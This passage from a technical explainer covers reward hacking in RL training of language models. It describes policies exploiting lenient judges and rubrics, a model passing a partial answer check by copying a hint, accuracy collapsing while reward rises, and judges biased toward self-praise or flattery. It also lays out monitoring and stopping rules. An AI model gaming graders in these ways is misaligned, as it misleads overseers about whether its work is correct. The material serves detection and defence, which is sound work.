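Stronger models had the same problem, at least in 2025. The team chose 32 questions on which the small model had reached the correct answer only through flawed reasoning. By its count, 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini also reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. The team picked these questions because they tend to elicit shortcuts, so the rates should be lower on ordinary problems.

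A low rubric score was a good sign that a solution had reached the right answer by flawed reasoning. The team trained a reward model to score solutions from 0 to 10 against a rubric written for each problem. Of the solutions that scored 0, 98.2 per cent had this flaw, but so did 17.6 per cent of those that scored 10. Solutions that pass both the rubric and the answer check therefore need checking too.

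Training with these rubric scores instead of the answer check cut miracle steps from 175 to 50. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which the team attributes to longer derivations with more room for mistakes. The share of 2024 AIME problems solved with both a right answer and sound reasoning in at least one of 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7 to 62.6 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the reward model, and judged whether the reasoning was sound. A check against human annotators found no bias towards the rubric-trained model, but one wrongly approved solution among the 1,024 attempts is enough for a problem to count as solved.

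### Does an answer check reward bad reasoning?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, make the case for the answer check. Let $p$ be the share of responses with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning gives a right answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for unsound reasoning. With large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

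$$\bar A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha - \beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar A_{\text{unsound}} = -\frac{p(\alpha - \beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, training on answers alone favours sound reasoning on average.

We can apply these formulas to the SRaR audit if we treat its solutions as one large group. Of the 212 solutions with sound reasoning, 194 had the right answer, so $\alpha$ is 0.92. Of the 785 with unsound reasoning, 194 had the right answer, so $\beta$ is 0.25. The average advantage is then +1.08 for sound solutions and −0.29 for unsound ones.

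But each lucky solution still gets +1.25, the same as a sound solution with the right answer. Unsound reasoning earns less on average only because it fails the answer check three times in four. On a problem whose answer the model has memorized, $\beta$ could be close to $\alpha$, and the answer check would do little to favour sound reasoning. The cell for right answers with low judge scores is therefore most useful when counted separately for each problem. If one problem keeps producing such responses, removing it from the training set may be best.

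### When the judge's score rises and accuracy collapses

The opposite disagreement, where the judge approves wrong answers, becomes more common when the policy learns to exploit the judge. Tao and colleagues saw this in runs that used only the reward model's scores, without HERO's bands or an answer check. They tracked the average reward alongside accuracy on MATH-500.

| Training problems | Average reward | MATH-500 accuracy |
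|---|---|---|
| Hard to verify | From below 5 to above 30 by step 100 and above 40 by step 150 | About 75% at step 50, below 20% at step 100, near zero at step 150 |
| Mixed | Rose steadily past 35 | About 80% at step 100, near zero at step 150 |
| Easily checked | Rose more slowly | About 80% by step 120, then stable |
| DAPO's problems | Rose moderately | 75–78%, stable |

The worst run had the highest reward. Accuracy can also collapse with little warning. At step 100, the mixed run was as accurate as any run in the table, but by step 150 its accuracy was close to zero. Testing accuracy every 50 steps could have missed the whole decline, while testing every 10 steps would probably have caught it in time to save a good checkpoint. The team's main results list 79.6 per cent on MATH-500 for reward-model training on hard-to-verify problems, presumably from a checkpoint saved before the collapse.

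The reward model had learned from problems with checkable answers, which may be why its scores were harder to exploit on such problems.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a useful summary of how well a judge's scores agree with the answer check. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for random scores.

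In the group of four, there are four pairs to compare. A (0.5) and B (0.9) both beat D (0.3), B ties with C (0.9), and A loses to C. The AUROC is

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0}{4} = 0.625$$

Tao and colleagues computed this figure for each group of rollouts from one training step on easily checked problems. The median was the 0.92 given earlier, but the average was only 0.79 because the reward model ranked the rollouts in a minority of groups very badly. The figure was at least 0.9 in 56.8 per cent of groups and near chance, between 0.4 and 0.6, in 13.7 per cent.

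A single group's AUROC means little, because a judge that scored at random would exceed 0.7 in 17 per cent of groups with four right and four wrong answers. The average over a few hundred groups is much steadier, and a fall in that average during training would be a warning that the policy is finding responses the judge misranks. Tao and colleagues measured the average at only one step, on the kind of data where accuracy stayed stable, so their figures don't show how early it would have fallen in the runs that collapsed.

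AUROC doesn't change if the judge's scores for right and wrong answers all rise by the same amount, because their ranking stays the same. An engineer should therefore also record the share of wrong answers that the judge passes at a fixed threshold.

### Weak judges and incomplete rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues studied the same kind of divergence with rubrics. They trained models on medical and science prompts with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same rubrics to the same responses but did not influence training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 82.9 per cent of medical criteria and 75.8 per cent of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on about 92 per cent of both.

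Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 13 of those points, the rate is 65 per cent.

With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical prompts and from 63 to 75 per cent on science prompts. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. The training reward kept rising in both runs, so it could not be used to detect the decline.

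The team sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of error:

- The response met only part of a criterion (36.0 per cent).
- The judge gave credit for something the response implied but never stated (34.6 per cent).
- The response covered a related point or the general topic instead of the one required (29.4 per cent).

The second kind of error could inflate Response A's score. The response drops the negative root without giving a reason, and a lenient judge might credit it with the reason anyway. That would add three points and raise the score from 0.5 to 0.8.

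The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, but in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that better-written criteria could help with any judge. If a criterion combines two requirements, for example, an engineer can split it into two.

A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. For the medical model trained with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. Its ratings of factual correctness fell by 0.85 points on a seven-point scale, and its ratings of relevance fell by 1.10. Comparing judgments made with and without a rubric can therefore reveal a gap in the rubric even when no answer check exists.

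### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap. The policy writes responses to held-out prompts with the rubric included in its instructions. The training code then measures how probable the policy finds those same responses with and without the rubric:

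$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[\log \pi(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log \pi(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt and rubric})\right]$$

The logarithms are averages per token. If they are −1.1 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.2. As the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being given them, the gap moves towards zero.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the weak judge, the gap levelled off or reversed midway through training, while the training reward peaked only at or near the end. The team used one seed per run, but the pattern held for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

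The gap can warn of a weak judge, but it can't detect what the rubric omits, because it measures how closely the policy follows the rubric. With the strong medical judge, the gap kept improving until the final checkpoint, even though the panel preferred the untrained model when judging without rubrics.

### When the policy exploits the answer check

A policy can also exploit the answer check, which has so far served as the more trustworthy grader. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, built a small demonstration in which a model with half a billion parameters had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. A response was correct only if every digit was right, but the check covered only the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint with the correct last two digits and wrong digits before them, so copying the hint was enough to pass.

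The model first learned from a set of examples in which 30 per cent were correct, 30 per cent were wrong but passed the check, and 40 per cent failed it. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4 per cent of its responses to test prompts passed the check, but only 2.2 per cent were correct.

Such a result isn't inevitable. In the simplest case that Moya and colleagues analyse, the policy chooses among one correct response, one wrong response that the check accepts, and one that it rejects. If their probabilities are $p_G$, $p_H$ and $p_N$, the balance between the two accepted responses changes at the rate

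$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = p_N\,(p_H - p_G)$$

The accepted response that is already more common gains on the other. In a larger simulation, correctness rose throughout when 10 per cent of accepted responses were wrong at the start, and fell throughout when half were. At 30 per cent it rose at first and then fell, so early gains in training may not last.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone isn't enough to detect the problem. Two tasks could have the same prompts and the same check, with every accepted response correct in one task and some wrong in the other. The rewards, updates and logs would be identical, so no program that reads only those logs could tell the two tasks apart. A judge that reads the whole response can supply some of the outside information about correctness needed to detect the errors. In the digit task, a judge that compared every digit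 would have rejected nearly all the accepted responses, so they would have been counted in the lower left cell of the table.

The team also used this information to correct training. Their method audits a sample of accepted responses to find which are correct, then adjusts the update to make the wrong ones less likely without slowing the rise in acceptance. Auditing every accepted response brought correctness to 97.2 per cent, and auditing a quarter of them brought it to 95.2 per cent.

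People couldn't audit a quarter of the accepted responses throughout full-scale training. SRaR trained on 128 prompts per step with eight responses each, so if the answer check accepted nearly all of them, people would have to audit about 256 responses per step. A stronger judge would have to provide most of the labels, and its mistakes would weaken the correction. A much smaller sample is enough for monitoring.

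### Setting up the monitoring

An engineer can put these results together into a routine that runs alongside training.

1. **Set aside checkable prompts.** A few hundred problems with known answers, which the policy never trains on, should resemble the judged tasks as closely as possible. A second, more careful check should grade them, so that a flaw in the training check doesn't affect both.
2. **Measure both error rates over time.** Every 10 steps or so, record the share of correct answers that the judge fails and the share of wrong answers that it passes, along with the average AUROC.
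3. **Have people read responses from every cell.** The readers shouldn't know which cell a response came from.
4. **Write down the stopping conditions before the run starts.** It is tempting to explain away a warning when the reward is still rising.

The two shares in the second step are more informative than one overall disagreement rate. In the SRaR audit, the step judge found fault with 50 per cent of the correct answers and found no fault with 3 per cent of the wrong ones, so it disagreed with the answer check on 21 per cent of answers overall. If lucky answers became rarer during training while the judge passed more wrong answers, the total could stay at 21 per cent even though the problem had become much more serious. The total also changes as the policy solves more problems, even if neither grader's error rate changes.

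Sample size limits the precision of these figures. With 400 prompts, a disagreement rate of 21 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points, so a change of less than 6 points between two checkpoints could easily be chance. The audits are even less precise. If people read 30 responses that both graders approved and find no fault, almost 10 per cent of all such responses could still be faulty.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran experiments that can help in choosing stopping conditions. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they added a known bias to a judge, such as half a point extra for a response that praises itself, and kept a second score without the bonus. They dated the start of reward hacking to the first step at which two signals had both passed a threshold: the gap between the two scores, and how often high-scoring responses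 showed the behavior that earned the bonus. Requiring both signals makes a false alarm less likely.

Hacking began in six of the eight set-ups, between step 68 and step 478. In five of those six, use of the trick rose by at least 40 per cent within the next 100 steps. Tricks that were already associated with good responses in the first 60 steps tended to spread sooner. Early in training, an engineer could therefore check which surface features, such as headings or compliments, are most common in high-scoring responses.

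A real run has no clean score, but accuracy on the held-out problems can take its place. It is reasonable to pause the run when that accuracy has fallen more than two standard errors below its best value while the judge's average score on the same problems has risen. It is also reasonable to pause when the judge passes twice as many answers that the answer check marks wrong as it did at the start, and human readers confirm that those answers are wrong. If the readers find that the answers are right, the answer check needs repair and the judge may be fine.

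After a pause, training should resume from a checkpoint saved before the two curves separated, because the latest one would retain the behavior that triggered the warning. The disagreement rate and the second check should also stay out of the reward. Otherwise the policy would learn to satisfy them too, and they would no longer provide an independent warning.

### Tasks with no answer check

The held-out problems show whether the judge is still reliable on tasks with known answers, but they may reveal little about how it grades essays or advice. A policy could learn to flatter the user or add needless disclaimers when giving advice, without any sign of either in its maths answers. The collapse in HERO's reward-model runs was visible on MATH-500 because training and testing both involved maths.

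For open-ended tasks, an engineer can compare judges with one another instead. A stronger judge with the same rubric can reveal the training judge's mistakes, and a judge without the rubric can reveal what the rubric leaves out. Both comparisons worked in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, but disagreement doesn't show which judge is right, and the judges may share weaknesses.

Wang and colleagues found a case where the damage from a biased training judge did not show up in an outside judge's scores. They trained one model on health prompts with a judge that favoured blessings and good wishes. That model scored 43.2 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without the bias. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses to general prompts, the two models scored 10.7 and 10.6 respectively.

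When judges disagree and there is no answer key, subject experts have to decide. They can compare responses from the current policy and an earlier checkpoint without knowing which is which. With 100 pairs, a 60 to 40 preference for the earlier checkpoint is about two standard errors from an even split, so confirming a smaller decline would take several hundred pairs.
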